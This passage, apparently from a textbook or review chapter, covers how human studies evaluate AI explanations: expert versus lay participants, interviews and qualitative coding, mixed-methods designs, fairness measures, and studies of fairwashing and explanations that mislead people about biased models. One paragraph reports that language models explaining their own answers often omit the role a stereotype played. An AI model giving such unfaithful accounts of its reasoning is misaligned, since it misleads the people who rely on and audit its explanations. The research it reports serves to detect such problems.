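In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested the same type of explanation with experts and lay people. The models used in the study first detect features that people have names for, such as scaly skin, then use them to reach a result. Users could see the detected features, and some could correct them.

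Twelve dermatology specialists and trainees each diagnosed ten skin images with the help of such a model. The model was right on 70% of the images, and the doctors were right 78% of the time. They agreed with the model's first suggestion in 78% of cases. If each image had only two possible answers, these figures imply that the doctors accepted about 90% of the model's right suggestions and about half of its wrong ones. All the doctors saw explanations, so the study can't show whether explanations helped them.

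In the other study, 104 lay people, mostly university staff and students, played the card game blackjack with advice from a model. Seeing the features the model had detected improved their choices significantly. When the advice came from the more accurate of two models, they were right 91% of the time if they saw the features and 85% if they didn't.

Lay people also gave higher ratings than doctors, averaging 0.75 out of 1 on a questionnaire about explanation quality, compared with 0.68. But one group of lay people who received no explanations averaged 0.74 on the same questionnaire, so they may have been rating the advice or the game. The lay people and doctors also did different tasks, so the gap between their ratings can't be attributed to expertise.

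Berger and colleagues provide a better test for dermatologists, because their data include both doctors who received only an AI's advice and doctors who received the advice with an explanation. The explanations did not improve the diagnoses. In an alternative without explanations, a doctor and the AI decide independently, and a second doctor settles any disagreement. This procedure did better by about 3 percentage points. It takes more work, since a second person had to decide in 22% to 49% of cases across the ten datasets, but it gives hospitals another option to compare with explanations. Both this analysis and the study by Furby and colleagues measured diagnoses, not what happened to patients afterwards.

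Berger and colleagues compared the procedure with explained advice in 16 conditions from four datasets, and the procedure was more accurate in 11. Explained advice was more accurate in three, all from a study on spotting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time. Advice can help even someone who knows nothing about the task, but a second person who is guessing can't settle a disagreement. Recruiting people who can barely do a task may therefore make AI advice look better than it would with professionals.

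Experts can also judge whether an explanation suits their work. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), experienced physicians rated AI-generated explanations as reasonably plausible, comprehensible and complete. But the physicians were reluctant to use them to explain a decision to a colleague, partly because the explanations were not specific enough to the case and didn't indicate how reliable they were. Lay participants could have rated comprehensibility but would not have known what a physician's colleague expects to hear.

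### When a simplified study is enough

Lay people are the right participants when they are the intended users. A bank that wants to know whether applicants understand its refusal letters should test the letters on people who apply for loans. It can use invented applications, as long as the letters resemble real ones and participants have to answer questions about them.

A simplified task is also enough to test a basic requirement, such as whether people can read a new kind of chart. If most participants misread a correct chart when they have plenty of time, a busy loan officer will probably misread it too. This reasoning doesn't apply to charts that require specialist knowledge, since lay people may misread a chart that a dermatologist would understand.

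A good result in a simplified study is weak evidence that explanations improve professional decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people's performance on forward simulation, where they predict a model's output, did not indicate how well explanations helped them with a real decision task. Loan officers, for example, rarely need to predict a model's output, but they do need to notice when it is wrong.

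If researchers must simplify a decision task, they should keep whatever could change people's behaviour. The fraud experiments suggest that this includes the usual share of positive cases, the cost of each kind of error and the option to ask a colleague. Researchers should also keep the AI's usual error rate. If a bank's model is wrong in 10% of cases but the experiment shows participants wrong advice in 50%, they may learn to distrust advice that they should normally follow.

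A study with only a few experts can still be useful if it makes the right comparisons. With only three analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues randomly assigned orders, rather than people, to the conditions. A bank with a few loan officers could do the same with loan applications. It could also give each officer the conditions in a different sequence, so that the effect of practice is not mistaken for an effect of the explanations.

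## What do interviews and open answers add to the numbers?

A test can show that loan officers miss a model's mistakes, but not why. The officers may have misread a chart, ignored it, or needed a fact that the explanation left out, and each problem has a different remedy. To find out which, researchers have to ask the officers or listen to them while they work.

In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are thinking as they do a task. This captures confusion as it happens, though talking may change how they do it. In a semi-structured interview, the researcher covers a fixed list of topics but can follow up on interesting answers. Hundreds of people can answer an open survey question, but the researcher can't ask them what they meant.

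When researchers combine quantitative and qualitative methods, they mostly use open survey questions, which take the least effort. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 studies, of which 65 were quantitative, 20 were qualitative and 36 combined the two. Of those 36, 22 used open survey questions and only five used interviews.

### Turning answers into data

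To compare what different people said, researchers sort it into categories, a procedure called qualitative coding. They divide the answers into excerpts and give each excerpt one or more labels, or codes. A written codebook defines each code and gives an example. If a bank asked refused applicants what they would do next, one entry might be:

The code *treats a score as advice* applies when an applicant assumes that a higher value for a factor would help, only because that factor counted against them. For example, an applicant might say, "My age was negative, so it'll be better when I'm older."

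Two people then code the same answers separately, to test whether the definition is clear enough for others to apply. Suppose they code 50 answers:

| | Coder B: applies | Coder B: does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: applies | 15 | 5 |
| Coder A: does not apply | 5 | 25 |

They agree on 40 of the 50, or 80%, but some of that agreement is luck. Each coder applied the code to 40% of the answers, so by chance they would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

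kappa = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

Two coders can agree on 80% of answers without ever agreeing on where a rare code applies. If each applied the code to five of 50 answers, but never to the same one, they would still agree on the other 40. Chance alone would give 82% agreement, so kappa would be −0.11.

Krippendorff's alpha is a similar statistic that works with any number of coders, and here it would be 0.59. A common minimum is 0.67, so these two coders should discuss their ten disagreements, clarify the definition and try again on new answers. A high score would mean that they apply the definition in the same way, but the definition could still be a poor one.

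### What nine people can establish

For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. The participants studied a model's score for one applicant who wanted a higher credit limit. They saw three explanations, one at a time: SHAP attributions, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change if one feature varied. With each one, they answered the same four questions, including which features mattered most and what the applicant could change, and described their reasoning. No single explanation contained the answers to all four questions.

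Participants rarely noticed when an answer was missing. One concluded from the negative attributions that the features "contributed negatively, so their values were low and we need to increase them". But an attribution describes the effect of a feature's current value, not the effect of increasing it. The interview revealed this mistaken assumption, which a multiple-choice test would have recorded only as a wrong answer.

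The interviews also cast doubt on showing several explanations together as a remedy. The three explanations together answered every question, but some participants who saw all three still relied on their favourite and either treated the others as confirmation or ignored them.

Interviews are much worse at measuring how common a misreading is. Seven of the nine participants assumed that the features changed in the counterfactual were the most important. Even if the nine had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 97%. But they had answered flyers on social media, so the sample was not random.

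Finding a problem takes fewer people than measuring how common it is. If a fifth of applicants misread a letter in a particular way, the chance that at least one of nine interviewees does so is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%. If the misreading affects one applicant in 20, the chance is only 37%.

Researchers often keep interviewing until new participants stop raising new themes, a point called saturation. Reaching it is the best answer to the objection that small samples don't generalise. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), based on 20 interviews, cites research showing that similar studies often reach saturation within 9 to 17 interviews. Xuan and colleagues stopped at nine because they had reached it. Saturation suggests that a study has found the common themes among the kind of people it interviewed. It doesn't show how common each theme is, and interviews with applicants can't reveal what loan officers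 need.

A study with even fewer people can show only that something is possible. In *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026), three specialists evaluated a tool that displays decision rules beside attributions. The one without a background in explainable AI found it harder to connect the rules with the attributions. The designers now know that this difficulty can occur, but not whether the specialist's background caused it.

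People also can't always report their own reasons accurately. In Baer and colleagues' heat-map experiment, some participants predicted the AI well but described its rule wrongly.

### Three ways to combine words and numbers

A mixed-methods study collects both quantitative and qualitative data and follows a plan for combining them. *Practical Guide to Achieve Rigor and Data Integration in Mixed Methods Research* describes three basic designs that differ mainly in which kind of data researchers collect first.

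In an exploratory sequential design, researchers start with qualitative data, such as interviews, and use it to build the measures. Kaur, Nori and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), an early study of how data scientists use explanation tools. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then planted those problems in a dataset. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, to imitate a careless way of filling in missing values. They watched 11 other data scientists explore the data with an explanation tool. Four noticed the problem with the ages, and only one noticed that one category appeared under several names. The researchers then tested the main findings in a survey of 197 data scientists. They concluded that data scientists trust these tools too much, and that few can accurately describe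 what the tools' charts show.

Xuan and colleagues also used their interviews to build a ten-question test. Each question included the option "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the correct answer to six of them. Among people who had seen only the explanations, those with attributions answered 28.7% of these six correctly, and those with curves answered 16.4% correctly. Other participants had first practised with a chatbot that warned them when a question went beyond the explanation, then showed them an explanation that could answer it. Of these participants, those with attributions answered 65.7% of the six correctly, and those with curves 60.6%. They also did better on the four answerable questions, so they had not just learned to choose "cannot tell" every time.

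This experiment, with 316 participants, measured what the interviews could not. But the researchers didn't test a chatbot that gives extra explanations without the warning, because the interviews had suggested that it doesn't reliably correct misreadings. They relied on nine interviewees' reactions instead of a comparison group, so we don't know how much the extra explanations would have helped on their own.

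In an explanatory sequential design, researchers collect numerical data first and then use interviews to explain the results. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* asked eight physicians to explain ten diagnoses themselves and then rate an AI's explanations. The physicians often argued by ruling out other diagnoses, yet they gave low ratings to AI explanations that did the same. In interviews afterwards, they objected that the AI used the same types of argument for every case, however simple or ambiguous. The ratings alone might have led the developers to drop this type of argument, but the physicians wanted it fitted to the case. However, the interviewers began by presenting the overall results, so the physicians may have been devising reasons for the group's ratings instead of recalling the reasons for their own.

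In a convergent design, researchers collect both kinds of evidence in the same period and compare them. *How do community-based eye care practitioners approach depression*, a health study, lists four possible outcomes: the two sources may confirm each other, give different but compatible findings, overlap while one goes further, or conflict.

### Explaining shift plans to ward managers

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) collected both kinds of evidence in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*. They built a program that suggests changes to a hospital ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off when a shift has too many staff. The participants were 16 staff at one hospital: 12 ward managers or assistant managers, who regularly draw up such plans, and four nurses.

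Each person saw six suggestions with explanations and six without, and accepted or declined each one. Half the participants saw the suggestions with explanations first. The explanations were brief, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Participants thought aloud and wore glasses that tracked their gaze. They completed questionnaires after each version and gave a short interview at the end.

A joint display, which *Navigating Integration in Mixed‐Methods* recommends, puts such results side by side with an interpretation. Here, the last column gives the conclusion a researcher might have drawn from that source alone:

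| Source | Without explanations | With explanations | Conclusion from this source alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and think-aloud | – | 11 people found them useful, and 3 complained of too much information | Explanations help |
| Trust questionnaire | 5.35 | 5.32 | Explanations don't affect trust |
| Suggestions accepted, of 6 | 4.44 | 4.50 | Explanations don't affect decisions |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 5.69 | 5.75 | Explanations don't affect confidence |
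| Share of gaze on the suggestions | 18.8% | 23.7% | People read the explanations |
| Share of gaze on the schedule | 71.2% | 63.5% | Explanations distract people from checking |

Only the two changes in gaze were statistically significant. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations partly replaced people's own checking and served as reassurance. This is plausible, but explanations also make the suggestions longer to read, which leaves a smaller share of the time for everything else. A good explanation might also help an expert check the schedule faster. To tell these possibilities apart, the study would have needed some suggestions known to be bad. It recorded how many suggestions people accepted, but not whether they were right to do so.

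The interviews are weak evidence that explanations increased trust. One participant answered "Yes" when asked whether the explanations had helped to improve trust in the AI, but the question was leading, and the trust questionnaire showed no such increase. The interviews also showed that three people had not noticed the explanations, which may be one reason the averages barely changed.

With 16 participants, the study's questionnaires could reliably detect only fairly large effects, of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more. Participants also rated explainability almost the same for the version without explanations (5.25) as for the version with them (5.28), so this scale probably measured their opinion of the whole program.

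In another part of the study, people's comments were consistent with their scores and helped explain them. The program forecast how many staff a ward would need, and some versions of the chart had a shaded band that was wider when the forecast was less certain. Adding the band lowered people's confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7. People were good at finding the days that required action, with an F1 score of 0.94, but scored only 0.38 and 0.31 when asked for the days with the least and most uncertainty. Think-aloud recordings showed that they looked for the band's highest or lowest point instead of its width, even after reading a note on how to interpret it, so designers could see what to fix.

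Four researchers separately coded some of the interviews, and their agreement (alpha) was between 0.44 and 0.62, below their minimum of 0.67. After they revised the codebook, it was between 0.42 and 0.55. They then coded some excerpts together, simplified the codebook and had at least two people code each remaining interview, but they did not report a final agreement score. Their count of 32 positive, 4 negative and 13 neutral remarks about explanations is therefore approximate. The finding that participants misread the band is better supported, because it fits the low test scores and is clear from the participants' own words.

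### Choosing the quotations

Authors can make an interview study support almost anything by choosing what to quote. A supporter of explanations could quote the participant in the nurse-scheduling study who said "Yes", and a critic could quote the one who preferred the version without explanations because "Less is more".

Reporting how many people made each kind of comment is a simple safeguard against misleading quotations. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, one participant said that the feature-based explanations "explain well the rationale behind accepting or rejecting the loan". Eight participants found these explanations helpful, but 12 said they were hard to understand.

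Researchers can also publish the codebook, and the transcripts if participants agree. They can remove clues about which version a participant saw before anyone codes the answers, and look for comments that contradict their main theme. Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral (2023), in *An operational framework for guiding human evaluation in Explainable and Trustworthy AI*, recommend registering the whole evaluation plan in advance. For interviews, this could include the questions and the plan for comparing the answers with the numbers.

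### The Dagstuhl case studies

Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, hosted a seminar in 2025 on reusable designs for evaluating explanations. Stumpf, Teso and Daly present three examples in *Explainability in Focus*, the seminar's report.

| Case | What participants do | What the researchers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour images | Medical experts correct a model's labels on 20 images, about 3 of them wrong | Corrections with and without explanations, and the model's accuracy after retraining |
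| Hiring | Applicants, hiring managers and watchdogs judge a model that screens candidates | Ratings and understanding with different explanations |
| Intensive care | Nurses choose which patient gets a free bed, before and after seeing the AI's ranking | Choices with no explanation, a counterfactual or an attribution, separately for right and wrong rankings |

The seminar's participants wanted technical checks of faithfulness and stability before any study with people. They suggested including only three mistakes among the 20 images, because frequent errors would quickly destroy trust. Each expert would then have three chances to catch an error, so the study would need many experts or more images.

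These three plans rely almost entirely on numbers. The hiring study includes an open question about what other information would have helped, but none of the plans includes interviews, so if the nurses ignored the explanations, the researchers would have to guess why.

Stumpf and colleagues also describe a problem with evaluating loan decisions. Nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so a bank can check its decisions only for the applicants it approved.

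### A plan for the loan example

Suppose a bank wants to know whether a new refusal letter is clearer than the old one, and whether attributions help its loan officers. It could combine the methods in four stages (the participant numbers are illustrative).

1. **Automatic checks.** The bank discards any letter that reverses the direction of a factor, and any attribution method that does no better than random scores on a removal test. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, argue for a similar division of labour, with mostly algorithmic tests of how a system generates explanations and user studies of how it presents them.
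2. **Interviews.** Twelve applicants read a letter while thinking aloud and say what they would do next. Loan officers talk through real files and say what they would need to know before overruling the model. Two people code the transcripts, and the bank uses the resulting list of misreadings and missing facts to revise the letter and write test questions.
3. **A task test.** The bank randomly gives 300 applicants the old letter or the new one, then asks questions that include some the letter can't answer. With 150 people per letter, it has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share who pass. Loan officers review past applications with and without attributions. Since the bank doesn't know how refused loans would have turned out, it plants errors, such as a mistyped income, and counts how many the officers catch.
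4. **More interviews.** The bank talks to people who failed the test, showing them their own answers and not the group's results. It also interviews a few who passed. Otherwise it might blame a phrase that confused everyone, including those who answered correctly.

Before the third stage, the bank writes down what it will conclude if the sources conflict:

| Conflict | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Applicants prefer the new letter but do no better on the test | The bank may call the letter more pleasant, but not clearer |
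| Applicants do better with the new letter but dislike it | Keep the content, change the wording and test again |
| Applicants do well with a letter that later turns out to misstate the model's reasons | Don't send it, because they have understood a false account |
| Interviewees reveal a misreading that is rare in the test | Fix it if it could cost an applicant money |
| Officers praise the attributions but catch fewer planted errors | Withdraw the attributions |
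| The interviews are favourable but the test is inconclusive | Treat the benefit as unproven and test more people |

Under these rules, the bank uses the test to determine whether people understand the letter, and the interviews to help explain the result. If the bank set the rules after seeing the results, it could believe whichever source favoured the new letter.

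## Do explanations help people judge whether a model is fair?

A woman refused a loan may understand every reason in her rejection letter and still wonder whether the bank would have approved a man with the same finances. Loan officers, regulators and journalists have similar questions, and many hope explanations will answer them. To test whether people judge fairness correctly, researchers must first choose a measure of fairness to check those judgements against.

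### Two measures of fairness

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define two common fairness measures in *Fairwashing*. Demographic parity requires a model to approve each group at the same rate. Equalized odds requires equal error rates, so that the model wrongly refuses the same share of good borrowers in each group and wrongly approves the same share of bad ones.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and the model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default, whatever their sex (the numbers are invented):

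| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Would default | 20 | 50 |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 72 (90%) | 45 (90%) |
| Approved, of those who would default | 4 (20%) | 10 (20%) |
| Approved in total | 76% | 55% |

The error rates are equal, but women's approval rate is 72% of men's (55 / 76). Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, note that American anti-discrimination law treats a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. Equalising the approval rates would make the error rates unequal, because to approve 76 women the bank would have to accept at least 26 of the 50 women who would default, or 52%, compared with 20% of the men who would default.

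The gap in approval rates here is (0.9 − 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.21. If error rates are equal across groups, the gap is zero only when both groups repay at the same rate, or when the model approves defaulters as often as borrowers who repay, which would make it useless. A model can therefore be fair by one measure and unfair by the other, so a study has to state which one it uses.

Perceived fairness is how fair people believe the model to be. Combining it with a stated measure gives four possibilities:

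| | User believes the model is fair | User believes it is unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Model is fair by the stated measure | Justified trust | False alarm |
| Model is unfair by that measure | Missed bias | Justified distrust |

A useful explanation increases people's trust in fair models and their distrust of unfair ones. If a study includes only an unfair model, an explanation that makes people suspicious of any model will appear to work very well.

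### Why a feature attribution can't settle the question

Suppose a bank's model approves all applicants who work full time and rejects all others. If 80 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women work full time, the approval rates are 80% and 50%. Yet a faithful attribution gives sex a score of zero for every applicant, because the model doesn't use it. Working hours are a proxy for sex in this example, which means they carry information about it.

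A large score for sex doesn't settle the question either. A model could use sex to offset the effect of working hours, which would bring the approval rates closer together. Some people would object to any use of sex in lending, but that is a third idea of fairness, based on how the model decides rather than on its results.

An attribution for one applicant doesn't contain an approval rate or an error rate. Anyone who has the model's decisions for many applicants can count the approvals in each group without an explanation. Error rates are harder to measure, because nobody can observe whether refused applicants would have repaid their loans. Explanations are more useful for finding out why the rates differ.

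### Explanations can be worse for some groups

Some explanation methods train a simple model to imitate the original one, and people then read the imitation. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) includes a proof that links the imitation's errors to fairness:

approval gap in the imitation − approval gap in the original = average error for men − average error for women

The error for each person is the imitation's output minus the original's. Suppose the original approves 76 of 100 men and 55 of 100 women, while the imitation refuses two of those men and approves 12 more women. Although the imitation agrees with the original on 186 of 200 people, or 93%, its approval gap between men and women is 7 points instead of 21. Anyone who judged the model by this explanation would underestimate the gap by two thirds.

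Checking faithfulness separately for each group would reveal the problem. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) measures the largest deviation of any group from the average and the average difference between groups. Here the imitation agrees with the original for 98% of men and 88% of women, so the two measures are 5 and 10 percentage points.

Such differences arise partly because minority groups often have fewer examples in the training data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), this makes SHAP scores and simple local models less reliable for them. But the problem can occur even with balanced data. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) applied six attribution methods to five small language models, using pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words, such as "she"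 and "he". Every method could produce significantly different scores for male and female sentences on metrics of faithfulness, robustness and complexity. The differences remained when they trained models only on unbiased data. With more than a thousand examples per gender, however, even tiny differences can be statistically significant, so users might not notice all of them.

Written explanations add another source of unfairness. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models write letters about 400 unfavourable decisions in lending, employment and education. For each person, they gave the language model the true sex, age or other protected attribute, withheld it, or changed it. Some groups received more false statements because the feature values that triggered these mistakes were more common among them. Separately, when the language models were given the protected attribute, they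 explained less to groups that have historically faced discrimination, or wrote about them more negatively. A bank would need to use a more faithful language model and also withhold the attribute, because the first removed the differences in false statements and the second removed most of the other differences.

When language models explain their own answers, they can also omit the role that bias played. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models often justify a stereotyped answer without mentioning the stereotype.

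### Early experiments and fairwashing

In an early experiment, reported in *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 people to judge a model that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. Half saw a model that was trained on the original data and counted being Black as a sign of higher risk. The other half saw one trained on data the researchers had adjusted to reduce this bias. The adjustment changed the model's weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036, where 0 means no effect. The two models were about equally accurate.

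Each participant judged six cases, including two in which changing the defendant's race would have changed the original model's prediction. They saw one of four kinds of explanation: the influence of each feature, statistics about past defendants with each characteristic, the outcomes of similar defendants, or a list of changes that would reverse the prediction.

People rated the biased model as less fair than the adjusted one, and the cases that depended on race as less fair than the others. The list of changes exposed these cases best, because it showed that the prediction would have been different for a defendant of another race. But this worked only for participants who thought using race was unfair. The third who considered race a fair or neutral factor did not rate the biased model as less fair. Dodge and colleagues found this pattern after trying several statistical models, so it needs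 confirmation. It suggests that people can read an explanation correctly and still disagree about what it means for fairness.

In the same year, Aïvodji and colleagues introduced the term "fairwashing" for promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They wrote a program that searches for short lists of rules that imitate an unfair model but look fairer. It minimises:

cost = (1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × approval gap + λ × number of rules

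Raising β makes the program give more weight to apparent fairness and less to faithfulness to the model. One model predicted who earns more than $50,000 a year, and its rates for men and women differed by 0.13. The program found rules that agreed with the model for 90.8% of people but had a gap of 0.058. In an audit, sex dropped from the second most influential feature in the model to the last in the rules. This was harder to do for a model of reoffending, because halving the gap reduced agreement to 74.8%, low enough for a careful auditor to notice.

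Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether explanations could fool law students into trusting an unfair model. They first asked 47 students which facts a bail model should use. All the students rejected race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider previous time in jail and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the facts most students wanted. They showed 41 of the students either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to use it.

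| What students saw | Agreement with the model | Race and gender included? | Jail and missed court dates included? | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual rules | 100% | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | 98.9% | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation 2 | 97.3% | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation 3 | 98.2% | No | Yes | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between 10% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. The four versions had nearly the same agreement with the model, so no one could have used an agreement score to identify the misleading ones.

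The explanations could leave out race and gender because other features carried much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can even agree with the model in every case and still mislead. If two features always have the same value, a model that uses the forbidden one and an explanation that uses the permitted one will give the same outputs for everyone. As with the "puppy" shortcut, only changing the input so that the two features differ would reveal which one the model uses.

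### A loan model that favoured men

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better explanations of an unfair model make people more suspicious of it, which neither of those studies of misleading explanations did. Most of its 818 participants knew little about machine learning. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex to recommend loans. In a test set, it recommended them for 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

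In the main comparison, 438 people each saw seven scenarios with one of six visualisations. One scenario showed a man and a woman who were otherwise identical but received different recommendations. Four of the visualisations (LIME, ELI5 and two kinds of SHAP chart) show how much each feature contributed to the prediction. The other two are ceteris-paribus profiles, which are curves showing how the prediction would change if one feature varied, and Anchors, which gives a rule that is enough to produce the prediction.

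To measure comprehension, the researchers asked whether the model would approve the applicant, which feature mattered most and which features pushed towards the decision. The perceived-bias score came from questions such as whether the model was fair and whether it included discriminating factors. These are the average scores:

| Visualisation | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
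| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall chart | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force chart | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, with a correlation of −0.28, or about 8% of the variation in trust. Perceived bias seems to explain the link. Each point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Together, that is 0.63 fewer points of trust for each point of comprehension. Once the researchers controlled for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant relationship with trust.

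The scores for the profiles and Anchors are low partly because two of the three comprehension questions ask about the influence of features, which these visualisations don't display directly. The perceived-bias score also measures more than perceived bias. It rises if a participant thinks the model lacks a useful feature, which might have nothing to do with sex.

The correlations can't show what causes what, so Kaufman and colleagues ran three experiments with another 380 people. In each, they compared two versions of a survey that differed in one respect. The effects are in standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

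| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit numbers to the ceteris-paribus profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Changing the design to make bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

For the second experiment, the researchers trained a model to have nearly equal approval rates for men and women, and for older and younger people. Its accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 81.4% for the biased model. Participants trusted the fair model more, so the explanations helped them distinguish it from the biased one, but only a little, even though the biased model approved men 17 times as often as women. The effect size was 0.33. If we picked one person who saw the biased model and one who saw the fair model, the person who saw the biased model would have the higher perceived-bias score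 only about 59% of the time (assuming roughly bell-shaped scores), where chance is 50%.

The third experiment compared two explanations of the same model. One had extra curves that appeared when participants pointed at a feature, and the other had a simpler chart. The extra curves made people perceive less bias and trust the model slightly more, but barely affected comprehension. A company could therefore make a biased model look better without leaving anything out of the explanation.

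The smaller effects are less certain than the paper suggests. It reports p-values below 0.001 even for effects of 0.20 to 0.27, with about 75 people per version. With groups that size, a standard test would give a p-value of about 0.18 for an effect of 0.22. The reported values would make sense if the analysis counted each person's seven answers as coming from seven different people, which makes results look more certain than they are. On the standard test, the effect of explicit numbers on comprehension and the effects of the fairer model on perceived bias and trust would still be significant, but the third experiment's effects would not.

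How participants expected the model to treat them mattered more than any of these changes. Those who thought it would give them a loan, or would be right to refuse them, trusted it 1.26 standard deviations more and perceived much less bias.

Some participants also mistook the fair model for a discriminatory one because sex and age were among its inputs. All 19 non-binary participants found the model they saw discriminatory, whether it was fair or biased. They may have had good reason, since the data included only two sexes and the researchers' measure of fairness compared only those two.

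### Accurate details that hide the bias

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) found that more information about an unfair model can increase people's trust in it. "Trust junk" is material in an explanation that makes people trust a model without telling them anything meaningful about it.

Their model predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam, using data on about 20,000 candidates from the 1990s. It predicts that every Black man will fail and that everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, while predicting that everyone will pass would be right 94.8% of the time. Its accuracy is lower because most of the Black men actually passed. Among candidates who passed, its predictions are wrong for all the Black men and nobody else, so it is as unfair as possible by both approval rates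 and error rates.

The researchers divided 83 people into three groups, who each reviewed eight candidates and predicted their results:

- The baseline group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model.
- The second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy.
- The third group saw all of this, with charts comparing the candidate's scores with other people's and profiles of three similar candidates.

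Everything on the screen was true, but the researchers left out which features the model used, and for the similar candidates they showed the actual exam results instead of the model's predictions. Otherwise, a participant might have noticed that the model would have failed a Black man who passed the exam.

People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups, and they also relied more on its wrong predictions. Their average score for trust in the model was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the baseline group. The second group's score of 20.1 did not differ significantly from either. The third group was also more satisfied with the explanation, with a score of 34.2 compared with 26.4.

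The effect on perceived fairness was weaker and less well supported than the increases in trust and agreement. Participants rated the model's fairness by race, fairness by gender, overall bias and overall ethics on scales from 1 to 7. Only the rating for race differed significantly between groups, averaging 3.9 in the baseline group and 4.8 in each of the others (p = 0.035). This difference would not remain significant after a simple correction for testing four ratings.

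Few people noticed the problem in their open answers, and one participant wrote that the model "has no racial or gender bias." In the baseline group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, and eight said that important information was missing. Both kinds of comment were less common in the groups with more information. Nobody in any group worked out the rule, and only three people described part of it.

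Correll and colleagues did not include a fair model, so some of those 12 people might have suspected any model whose profiles listed race and gender. The groups also differed in several ways, so we can't tell how much of the increase in trust came from the charts and how much from the similar candidates.

### Why information lowered trust in one study and raised it in the other

The two studies gave people different kinds of information, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Most of the visualisations that Kaufman and colleagues tested showed the influence of sex, so people who understood them saw part of the bias. Correll and colleagues added detail about the candidates and the model's accuracy, but didn't show that race and gender alone decided the outcome. People who read that detail carefully could easily get the impression that the model considered grades and test scores.

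Lakkaraju and Bastani's results fit this account, though they come from a single experiment with one model. Students mostly distrusted the model when the explanation included race and gender, even alongside the criminal history they wanted. They mostly trusted it when the explanation included criminal history but not race and gender. Trust seems to depend on whether the explanation shows which features decide the outcome, not on how much information it contains.

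People also need to recognise the deciding feature as a problem. Goyal and colleagues tested this with 350 people, who judged whether loan applicants would repay on time. Participants saw an AI's predictions, which were favourable for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. In one version, the profiles listed the applicant's gender. In the other, they listed the university instead, and the AI was less likely to make a favourable prediction for applicants from women's colleges. Some participants also saw an attribution.

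People rated the AI as less fair when the attribution included gender, but their ratings did not change significantly when it included the university, even though the attribution showed the bias. Some people adopted this bias as their own opinion. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college." People rated the AI as less fair after the researchers disclosed that it was biased and listed which universities were linked with women.

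Noticing bias did not make people's decisions fairer. In both versions, participants who saw attributions accepted fewer women than those who didn't, even when they rated the AI as unfair. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the attributions helped people justify the AI's predictions. In the university version, adding the disclosures to the attributions made decisions fairer, but not significantly fairer than those of people who saw neither.

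### When people accept unequal results

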